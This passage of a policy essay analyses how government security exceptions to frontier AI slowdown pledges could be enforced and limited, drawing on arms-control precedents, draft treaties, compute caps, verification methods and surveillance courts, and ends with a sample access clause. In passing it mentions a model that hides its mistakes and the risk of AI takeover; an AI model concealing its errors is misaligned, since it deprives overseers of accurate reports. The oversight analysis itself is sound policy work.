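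California's SB 53 gives some pledges more force by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. If a developer pledges in its framework not to deploy a model above a certain threshold, the state's Attorney General can seek penalties for a violation. The same pledge in a chief executive's essay does not by itself create a duty under SB 53 to follow it. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons. New York's RAISE Act will create similar duties.

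Investors may have a stronger claim than consumers. Basu mentions a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law lets investors sue over material falsehoods in a prospectus. If a company told investors that it was withholding a model from everyone while earning substantial revenue from a secret government contract to use it, the falsehood could affect the value of their shares.

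Contract law helps people who have negotiated for a promise. A hospital could make its purchase conditional on the developer keeping certain safeguards, and sue if the developer removed them. People who only read a blog post have no such agreement. A rival that paused in reliance on the post might argue that it would be unjust to let the developer go back on its word. But to win, the rival would have to explain that the two companies had expected each other to slow down. That is close to what the *Buist* plaintiffs are trying to prove, and courts do not enforce agreements that violate antitrust law.

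### Would secret government use break the pledge?

Which law governs access depends on exactly what was promised. Suppose an intelligence agency secretly uses a new Anthropic model in December 2026, while the company's November measures are in force.

The pause on "general release" would not literally forbid giving a government agency access. Readers might still feel deceived if they had thought Anthropic was withholding the model from everyone outside the company. Deception law covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, so their complaint would be strongest if Anthropic had described the existing users and left out the agency. Their complaint would be weak if Anthropic had announced only that the public would have to wait.

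The 14-day wait would not forbid the agency's use either, because it applies to Anthropic's own research on more capable models. But Anthropic would break its promise if it secretly began pretraining its next model during the six-week delay, even for the agency. It might argue that a specialised military model was not the "next model", but that argument would hardly apply to a large general-purpose model under another name.

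A company could supply an agency and still comply with the Accord if its controls, outside audit and board oversight covered the agency's version. If the company hid that version from its auditor, it would violate the Accord. The consequences would be only moral and political unless the company also made false statements about its audits. The agency would not violate the Accord in either case, because it made no commitments under it.

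A plaintiff who learned of the secret use might still be unable to prove it in court. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a private company for allegedly helping the CIA fly them to countries where they were tortured. The government intervened and invoked the state-secrets privilege. The federal appeals court for the western states dismissed the case by six votes to five, even though the defendant was a company and much of the story was already public. A suit against a California AI developer over its work for an intelligence agency would go to the same court.

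## How have similar exceptions worked in arms control and in research pauses?

Governments wrote security exceptions into promises of restraint before frontier AI. A US pause on funding risky virus research let the head of the funding agency exempt individual projects. The treaty banning biological weapons lets each state judge its own protective work. Under nuclear safeguards, a state must make an arrangement with international inspectors before it removes material for military use.

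### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, sometimes dangerous ones, to study them. On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It also asked researchers with existing federal funding or private money to stop such work voluntarily. A footnote in the policy let the head of a funding agency exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

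According to early press reports, the pause affected 18 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Reports when the pause ended in December 2017 put the total at 21, of which NIH had allowed 10 to resume. Several of the 10 concerned MERS, which was then killing people in Saudi Arabia. The virus did not infect ordinary mice, so researchers adapted it to mice to test vaccines and drugs, a kind of change the pause covered. The public-health case for these exemptions was strong, but NIH had chosen to fund the work and allowed nearly half of the stopped projects to restart without any outside review.

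Some work continued without an exemption because NIH decided that the pause did not apply to it. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a research group, whether its plan to combine parts of bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and offered to stop and notify NIH if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH agreed. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. An AI developer could similarly argue that a training run for an army was not "frontier" training and therefore needed no exception.

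Like Anthropic's measures of November 2026, the funding pause was temporary and depended on a forecast of what the work would produce. But journalists could count the pause's exemptions because NIH publishes its grants and scientists publish their results, while nobody outside government could count exemptions for classified AI projects. President Trump's May 2025 order suspending dangerous gain-of-function research went further than the 2014 footnote by requiring agency heads to report any exception to the White House science office for review.

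### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

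The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that openly made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that it had employed more than 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989. When American and British officials toured Soviet sites in 1991, Soviet officials told them the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

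The Soviet programme was illegal despite the protective exception, but the exception made the evidence ambiguous, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters and bacteria. The programme also affected how its staff saw the Americans. Alibek wrote that he had assumed the United States was cheating too, and changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. His superiors still wanted a report that the Americans had a weapons programme.

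The United States later tested the exception's limits itself. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret projects:

- The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet.
- A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed.
- Military intelligence planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered to defeat vaccines.

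Officials called all three defensive. The bomblet was the hardest to justify, because the convention's separate ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no exception for protective work. Weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a draft inspection protocol, partly because inspections could expose its biodefence secrets.

Two decades later, Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme through laboratories in Ukraine, and in 2022 it made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members voted against it and ten abstained. There was little evidence for the accusation, but the convention gave the United States no standard way to disprove it.

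Defensive AI work has the same ambiguity. A laboratory could train a deliberately dangerous model to study defences against it, much as the CIA built the bomblet. The convention is so hard to verify because its ban depends on purpose. A limit on the size of training runs would apply regardless of purpose, but an exception for "defence" would bring back the same difficulty.

### Paragraph 14 and nuclear submarines

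Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to explosives. The treaty does not forbid them to use a reactor to drive a warship. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state take material out of inspection for a military use that is not banned, in these steps:

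1. The state tells the agency about the activity and confirms that the material will not go into nuclear explosives or break any promise of purely peaceful use.
2. The state and the agency agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material.
4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

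The agency's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting. It "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". So the agency knows how much material is outside inspection, but has to take the state's word for what happens to it.

No state had completed the paragraph 14 procedure when Brazil and Australia began talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency about their submarines. Brazil is building its own submarine and plans to fuel it with low-enriched uranium from its own plants. Its safeguards agreement, shared with Argentina, has a variant of paragraph 14 that provides for "special procedures" while nuclear material is used for propulsion. Brazil argues that these procedures would keep the material under a form of safeguards.

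Australia is to receive submarines powered by weapon-grade uranium under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. Analysts estimate that the reactor core of a current American attack submarine holds about half a tonne of this uranium, nearly 20 times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Australia would receive the reactors as sealed, welded units and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. China objects that the deal undermines the NPT, and wants all IAEA member states to settle how paragraph 14 applies rather than leave it to Australia and the agency's secretariat.

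An army that receives a finished model but has no means of retraining it is roughly in Australia's position, because it holds something powerful that it cannot easily turn into something else. A state that exempts its own data centres is more like Brazil, because it keeps the means to produce more models. Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count. Model weights and research results are harder to account for, because copying them leaves the originals in place. If an army used exempted chips to develop a better training method, it would still have the method after the chips were returned to inspection.

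### How a rival would read an AI exception

If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models but exempted defensive work, each would judge the exemption by what the other could do under it, because neither could verify the other's intentions.

Chinese officials would know that US policy requires security agencies to obtain the strongest models without delay, and would have read the reports that the NSA used Mythos in offensive operations. American officials would know that Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work, and might suspect that a Chinese developer's exempt military project was its main project under another name. Each side would have reason to use its own exemption fully in case the other did. The agreement could then move frontier training from companies, where outside evaluators have some access, to military programmes, where they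 have none.

There is still a good case for having exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention would have been unacceptable if it had banned vaccines, and a government that expects to need an exception may refuse to join a treaty without one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that an agreement which preserves too little national sovereignty makes violations more likely. An exception with published terms also lets a state do some security work openly that it might otherwise do in secret. The scope of the exception matters a lot, because letting an army use an existing model during a halt advances the frontier far less than letting it train a new one.

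### Draft agreements on frontier AI

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. This would rule out training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

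These limits depend on the size of a run, not on who orders it. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence altogether. The draft would let people, and presumably armed forces, keep using existing AI. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

Even a small military exemption from that rule would allow many prohibited training runs a year, unless inspectors could confirm that the exempt site was not training models. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the prohibited threshold. An exempt military site with 1,000 would take 29 days, and one with 10,000 would take three days.

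The draft also restricts research, because better methods can produce stronger models from the same amount of computation. A military exemption for research would be even harder to police. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher also estimates, speculatively, that criminalising frontier research would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. An exempt defence laboratory would weaken that effect by giving researchers a legal employer.

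Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for such an agreement. The United States would also lose its technological lead, and inspections could leak sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think that racing to build superintelligence could cause human extinction. A government that considers extinction unlikely would probably want a broader security exception.

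A treaty can also allow states to withdraw. The NPT lets a party leave with three months' notice if it "decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Like GATT's security article, this leaves much to the state's own judgment. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it a day before it was due to take effect, and in 2003 claimed that it had only one day of notice left to give. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause, after giving the required six months' notice.

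Finke recommends a halt for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and should let signatories respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Withdrawal is more drastic than exempting one project, because it frees a state from the whole agreement. But the other parties learn of it before it takes effect, which is not true of a secret exemption.

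### What inspectors could see without learning secrets

Inspecting a military data centre need not reveal what the army is doing there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe methods that disclose different amounts:

| Method | What the inspector learns | What can stay secret | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | How many declared chips there are, and whether any leave | What the chips compute | Governments must admit inspectors |
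| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | The exact site and its work | A state might extract a chip's secret key and fake its location |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train a model together | Code, prompts and answers | Inspectors need continuing physical access |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the records are accurate | Most details, if the checking site is secure | Both sides must trust the same data centre |
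| Testing a model inside secure hardware | The result of an agreed test | The model's weights and the test's contents | Current chips may not withstand an attack by a state |

The limit on data flow suits a military exemption best. Groups of chips must exchange enormous amounts of data to train a large model, but little to answer questions with a finished one. An inspector could confirm, without reading any prompts, that an army's chips were in groups of, say, 128 with only a slow connection out of each group. The army could still use its model to plan supplies or analyse reports. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would need only minor changes to existing technology. Most of the other methods they studied would take years of research, although physical inspections could start at once and make up for some of the missing technology.

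These methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. A state might run an exempt project openly and a secret one elsewhere, and finding the secret one would require intelligence work. Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects, and suggests cash rewards and asylum for informants and their families. US financial regulators, who pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected, have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Soviet case supports giving whistleblowers priority, since a defector revealed what no treaty procedure had.

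Inspections on demand have a weaker record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power. Scher also proposes that national leaders declare secret frontier AI work a serious offence, even if a superior ordered it. A broad security exception would undermine that declaration, because an official could not easily tell whether the work they were ordered to do was unlawful or exempt.

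### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit development. Trump and President Xi Jinping decided to start an intergovernmental dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session had taken place by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails.

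Xi then visited Washington. According to China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Both governments announced a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements. Neither quoted sentence defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a government would have to report an accident in a classified military project. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

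A week later Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. But on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan did not include a commitment to slow development. The two countries therefore have no joint restraint yet from which either could exempt its security work.

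Trump and Xi came closest to a military limit in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This covers more than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts how armed forces use AI, and leaves them free to train any model. The word "major" also leaves room for disagreement about smaller operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

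Bessent said that competition between the countries would not affect the understanding. In the same interview he called US laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way will want to use its strongest models for defence during any slowdown. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

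## How could an exception be written so that the commitment survives it?

No joint slowdown has been agreed yet, so drafters can still choose which security work may continue while other work waits. A good exception lets an agency respond to a real threat while allowing rival developers and foreign governments to see how much restraint remains. It must specify who may have the model, for what purpose, in which version, with how much computing power and for how long. It must also specify who approves access, what users log, what the public is told and how access ends.

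### Who, for what, and which version

If the rule on who may receive a model is loose, the group of recipients can grow until the model is effectively released. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan Liu, criticises Executive Order 14409 for setting no public criteria for trusted partners. The version of the memo in the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests four criteria. Early access should help the partner do a specific job in protecting critical infrastructure, and the partner should have enough security to protect that access. The public benefit should match the partner's commercial advantage, and the partner should agree to log its use. A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify a company, but it could not be the reason for choosing it. Officials would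 re-evaluate partners periodically.

Liu's cautionary example is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 without publishing clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join.

These criteria suit power companies better than intelligence agencies. The NSA has no commercial advantage to weigh, and an exception for "the NSA" would cover both the staff who protect government networks and the staff who break into foreign ones. The clause should therefore name a team within the agency. Officials could object that foreign intelligence services would use a list of teams to choose targets, but only a reviewer needs the names. The criteria and the number of recipients are enough for the public.

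The exception should state its purpose, so that a tool for repairing software does not become a tool for espionage unless someone decides that it should. As with access for private defenders, the wording should specify whose systems the team may test or defend. Officials will answer that they cannot predict next year's threats, which is a good argument for having a quick way to approve new purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* similarly argues that Congress cannot foresee all the choices involved in government AI, let alone set rules for them in advance. This unpredictability is a weak argument, though, for approving every purpose at the start.

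The exception should also cover only one version of the model, or an agency that needed last year's model for one job could end up with every later one. A drafter can identify the version by its hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. The approval should list which safeguards are off, so that a team hunting for software flaws does not also get a model that answers questions about pathogens. A fixed version goes out of date as attackers improve their models, so the clause can let the developer correct faults after giving notice and require a new approval only for a more capable model.

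### How much computing power

Suppose developers use 100 units of computing power for capabilities research (work to make models more capable) and agree to a cap of 50. Security agencies want 20 units of this research to continue. The exception's effect depends on whether those 20 units count towards the cap.

| Rule | Other research | Security research | Total | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
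| Security work counts inside the cap | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% |
| Security work sits outside the cap | 50 | 20 | 70 | 30% |
| It sits outside and grows to 50 units | 50 | 50 | 100 | None |

If developers start with *B* units, agree to a cap of *C* and do *E* units of exempt work, the actual cut as a fraction of *B* is 1 − (*C* + *E*)/*B*. An exemption with no limit can therefore cancel the whole cut even if every developer complies with the agreement.

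In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of this kind. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research by about 70%, from 64% of its computing power to 19%, and uses most of what it frees to serve customers. If the cap exempted security research that used another 10% of the company's computing power, the cut would be about 55%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely fast progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They think even a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, which leaves little room for exemptions.

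Agencies have a serious objection to counting their work under the cap, because computing power is scarce. Lawfare notes that officials cited the shortage as one important reason the White House reportedly stalled the wider rollout of Mythos, and warns that the shortage could become a military problem once the armed forces depend on AI. But an agency can have priority for the 50 units without getting any extra. If it needs 30 in a crisis, other research drops to 20. Developers would want compensation, and it seems reasonable for a defence budget to pay it. The cap also need not limit an army that uses a finished model to plan supplies, because that isn't capabilities research.

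Including security work in the cap also makes it easier to keep the amount of that work secret. An auditor can confirm that the total is 50 without disclosing whether the agencies' share is 5 or 25. If the work is exempt, outsiders need the agencies' figure to know how much restraint is left.

Some officials would object to any cap because China might not observe it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have the outputs of weaker American models to train on and less advanced methods to steal. This is true only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work. The same argument is also a reason to limit exempt research, since spies can steal a model from a defence project as well as from a company.

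### When exempt work comes back

Exempt work can undo a cap on computing power even if the developer stays under the cap. Suppose a developer cuts its use from 100 units to 50, and its exempt security team then finds a training method that needs half as much computing power for the same result. If the developer adopts the method everywhere, its 50 units will do what 100 did before the agreement, though an auditor would still record a 50% cut.

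Some of this erosion is unavoidable, because ordinary research under a cap will find better methods too. Exempt work adds to it, and the results of that work can reach commercial models in several ways. A developer can build its next product on weights it trained for an agency, train models on transcripts of the agency's solved problems, or reuse the code. Its engineers can also return from the project knowing what worked, as the half-dozen whom Anthropic reportedly placed at the NSA might.

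The clause should bar developers from using weights, data, code or methods from exempt work in other models for as long as the commitment lasts. Larsen and Dean's example disclosure has an entry for the share of customer work that a company trains on, and an auditor could check a similar entry for security work. What staff learn on an exempt project is much harder to control. A developer could keep them off commercial training for some months afterwards, but they may still use ideas they remember when they return.

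A strict ban would also block safety repairs. If the security team discovered that a model hides its mistakes, the public version would need the repair too. The clause should allow safety repairs once a reviewer has checked that they do not also make the model more capable. The exemption needs careful wording because "security" can be read broadly. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts "safety and security work", according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In a company's pledge, that presumably means protecting its own systems and users. In an agreement with an exception for the state, an agency could say that training a better hacking model was security work. The test should be whether the work makes models more capable, whoever ordered it.

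### Time limits and approval

The most developed proposals for time limits come from Rasser and from the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. These proposals followed the export directive of June 2026 and address government orders that take a model away from its users, so they need some adapting to fit exceptions to a commitment.

Rasser's proposed review agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim about a model. It could then impose a temporary measure, but would have to get the evidence independently validated and issue a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the measure would lapse. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before an emergency order. The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would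 expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified a renewal.

The same rules would keep a temporary exception from becoming permanent, and a month is far shorter than the one-year waiver in Memorandum 11. But the lapse of an exception could take a tool from people who are fighting off an attack, whereas the lapse of a shutdown order gives customers their model back. An access clause therefore needs a short period for finishing work in progress. Intelligence officers, who might complain that their operations last for years, can apply for renewals. Producing new evidence each month is a modest burden for a programme that others have been told to do without.

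Deciding who should approve the exception is harder. If the agency that wants the model decides, the other conditions are only as strict as it chooses to make them. Liu criticises a related overlap in the executive order, which gives the NSA a part in both writing and applying the benchmark. Under Liu's plan, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would test models in secure facilities and report that a model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined, but the director would still decide. The plan would cost roughly $30–75 million in its first year.

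These centres have cleared staff, and the companies whose models they test do not fund them, which helps when they assess whether a developer has understated a danger. But the Pentagon sponsors the four centres that Liu names, so their independence from developers matters less in deciding whether the Pentagon should get a model that everyone else must do without. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes such centres as dependent on federal support and required to have a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them. They could supply good technical evidence, but somebody else should decide whether the Pentagon gets the model.

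The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI review models and that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau be allowed to restrict a model only if CAISI has issued a written finding. Rasser would build a new agency around CAISI and protect it with fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, guaranteed funding and a date by which Congress must renew it. CAISI is small for such a role, with about 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority. Until it does, any executive branch official who approves an exception answers to the same president as the agency requesting it.

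Agencies will say that an outside approver is too slow for an emergency and knows too little about operations. The rules can let agencies act immediately in an emergency and get approval afterwards. The approver can hire people who understand operations, and Rasser proposes borrowing staff from the NSA and the national laboratories. Borrowed staff should not review requests from the organizations that lent them.

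### Logs, publication and the end of access

Without logs, a reviewer can only ask the users what they did. The logs should show who used the model, for which task, with how much computing power, and whether anyone copied the weights. They would be valuable to a foreign spy because they would reveal which systems the agency was worried about. The agency can keep them on its own secure network, where the developer can't access them, as long as the reviewer can read them there. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that the reviewer can detect a later deletion.

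Publishing a notice of each exception also keeps the public and rival developers from believing that a pledge has none. Reporters could count the exemptions from the gain-of-function pause because the research was public, but for secret AI work somebody has to publish the count. A notice could give the type of user, the general purpose, the start and end dates and the number of renewals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests a similar approach to a developer's own security, in which the developer publishes an outline and gives the details to a designated agency on request. Officials may object that even a bare notice reveals that the government has a stronger model, but most adversaries will assume that anyway. Where the timing would reveal an operation, the notice can be delayed for a fixed period.

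Access also has to end in practice when the approval expires. An agency with a copy of the weights can keep using it, and its report that it deleted the copy proves little, since there may be another. It is safer for the developer or a third party to host the model, because the host can then end access by closing the agency's account. Agencies will resist this because US policy is to remove a supplier's power to switch off systems that agencies depend on. A neutral host, such as a national laboratory, would address much of that concern. If the work has to happen on an isolated classified network, the reviewer should count the copies at the start and watch the agency erase them.

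The proposals would supply different parts of such an exception:

| Proposal | What it would supply | What a drafter would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Criteria for users, a duty to log, outside technical tests | Criteria for agencies as well as companies; a decision-maker outside the Pentagon |
| Rasser | Emergency review, written reasons, automatic lapse, unclassified findings | A short period to finish urgent defensive work |
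| Atlantic Council | Public criteria, notice to Congress, renewal only on new evidence | A finding about the need for access instead of the harm from a model |
| Larsen and Dean | A cap on research and audited figures | An auditor with clearance to count secret work |
| Brennan Center | An independent authority created by Congress | Power over agencies' access as well as developers' releases |

A drafter would have to write the limits on model versions and on returning results largely from scratch.

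### Can cleared outsiders keep an agency honest?

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner already independently review secret surveillance. Neither has a general power to decide which AI models an agency may use, but their records show what an independent reviewer of secret AI work would need.

The American court has 11 federal judges, chosen by the Chief Justice, and usually hears only the government's side. It sees the application, the sworn facts behind it and the government's own reports of any violations. It can refuse an application or demand changes, but it has no inspectors to search an agency's systems. For one large programme aimed at foreigners abroad, it approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. A 2015 law requires the government to review the court's significant opinions for release, and lets the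 judges appoint outside lawyers with security clearance to argue against the government.

From 1979 to 2012 the court rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. That figure understates its scrutiny, because the government often amends or withdraws an application when a judge objects. By the court's own count, about a quarter of applications over three months in 2013 changed substantially during review.

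The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court failed mostly because it relied on what agencies told it. In 2006 it began to approve the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and in 2009 a judge found that the NSA had misdescribed how it was searching them. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign.

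Britain's commissioner is a senior judge who works with other judges and a staff of inspectors. For the most intrusive powers, a minister issues a warrant, and one of the judges must then approve it. In urgent cases the agency can start at once, but a judge must decide within three working days. If the judge refuses, the warrant ends and the judge can order the agency to destroy what it collected. Inspectors can demand documents and examine systems. The commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who publishes the report but can remove passages on security grounds.

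Inspection did not prevent a serious failure at MI5, Britain's domestic security service. MI5 kept intercepted data on systems without proper controls on copying and deletion. Some staff knew of the problem for years before MI5 told the commissioner in 2019, and during that time judges approved warrants based on incorrect assurances. The commissioner called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies found serious failings going back to 2014.

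A reviewer of AI exceptions would need British-style inspectors and a cleared lawyer to argue against each request, like those the American court can appoint. The reviewer should also get some evidence from outside the agency. A surveillance judge has few other sources, but an AI model leaves traces at the developer and the data centre. If an agency reports using 20 units of computing power and the data centre's records show 45, the reviewer knows something is wrong without understanding the operation. Evaluators embedded at the developer could supply the company's data for such comparisons.

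The reviewer must also be free to publish a bad result. Every quarter, it could issue one of three fixed statements: the parties kept the terms, they broke them, or the reviewer could not tell. Saying that the parties broke the terms would disclose no target or method, though officials would dislike it because it might embarrass them in the middle of an operation. If the reviewer could publish only good results, readers would soon take its silence to mean that the parties had broken the terms.

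### A sample clause and an urgent threat

A clause could combine these terms as follows:

1. A developer may give a withheld model to a named government team, solely to protect computer systems that the team has authority to defend.
2. The approval identifies one version of the model, the safeguards removed and the computing power allowed. Any training or capabilities research for the team counts towards the developer's cap.
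3. A reviewer independent of the agency and the developer must approve access. In an emergency, the head of the agency may start it by signing a description of the threat. Emergency access stops after 72 hours unless the reviewer approves it, and the agency may not use this route twice for the same threat.
4. Access ends after 30 days unless the reviewer renews it on new evidence. The team then has seven days to finish defending any system under attack.
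5. The team logs all use. The reviewer may read the logs and inspect both parties' systems.
6. No weights, data, code or methods from the work may enter another model during the commitment, except safety repairs that the reviewer approves.
7. The reviewer publishes the general purpose and end date within seven days, or within 90 if earlier notice would help an attacker.
8. When access ends, the agency deletes every copy of the model. The reviewer publishes whether the parties kept these terms. If they did not, others who made the same commitment may suspend theirs.

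Suppose that on a Friday evening attackers start shutting down pumps at water companies through a flaw that nobody can find, even with public models. A developer is withholding a better model. The head of CISA signs a page describing the attack, without having to wait for a judge or a committee. Within hours, a named team is searching the control software using the withheld model with its cyber filters off. The developer's cap is unaffected because the model is already finished.

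The reviewer has to decide by Monday evening. The team has found the flaw but needs to check the repair on several kinds of pump, so the reviewer approves the rest of the 30 days and delays the public notice until the repair is available. Many water companies are slow to install it. When the month ends, a list of the companies still exposed counts as new evidence for a renewal, but a general statement that the threat continues would not.

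The clause causes more difficulty if the existing model fails and CISA asks for a specialised one. Training it might take 15 of the developer's 50 units for a month. The developer would have to stop other research to make room, and the reviewer would have to approve the new version. This is slower than an open-ended exemption, and the delay could do harm in a bad enough emergency. The drafters could let the agency borrow units above the cap if the developer repaid them within, say, six months. The total over the period would stay the same, but the more capable model would still exist sooner than planned.

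The NSA might also want to use the model to break into the attackers' computers, which could be the quickest way to stop them. The clause forbids this because the team has no authority to defend those computers. A government that wants the option could write it into paragraph 1. Foreign governments might then trust the commitment less, but they would know that the exception covered attacks on other countries' networks.

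A developer can put these terms in its pledge and refuse to supply a withheld model without a contract that repeats them. The contract would bind the agency that signs it, but not an agency that obtains the model under a compulsory order. Only Congress could apply the terms to every agency and give the reviewer a legal right to enter a classified site.
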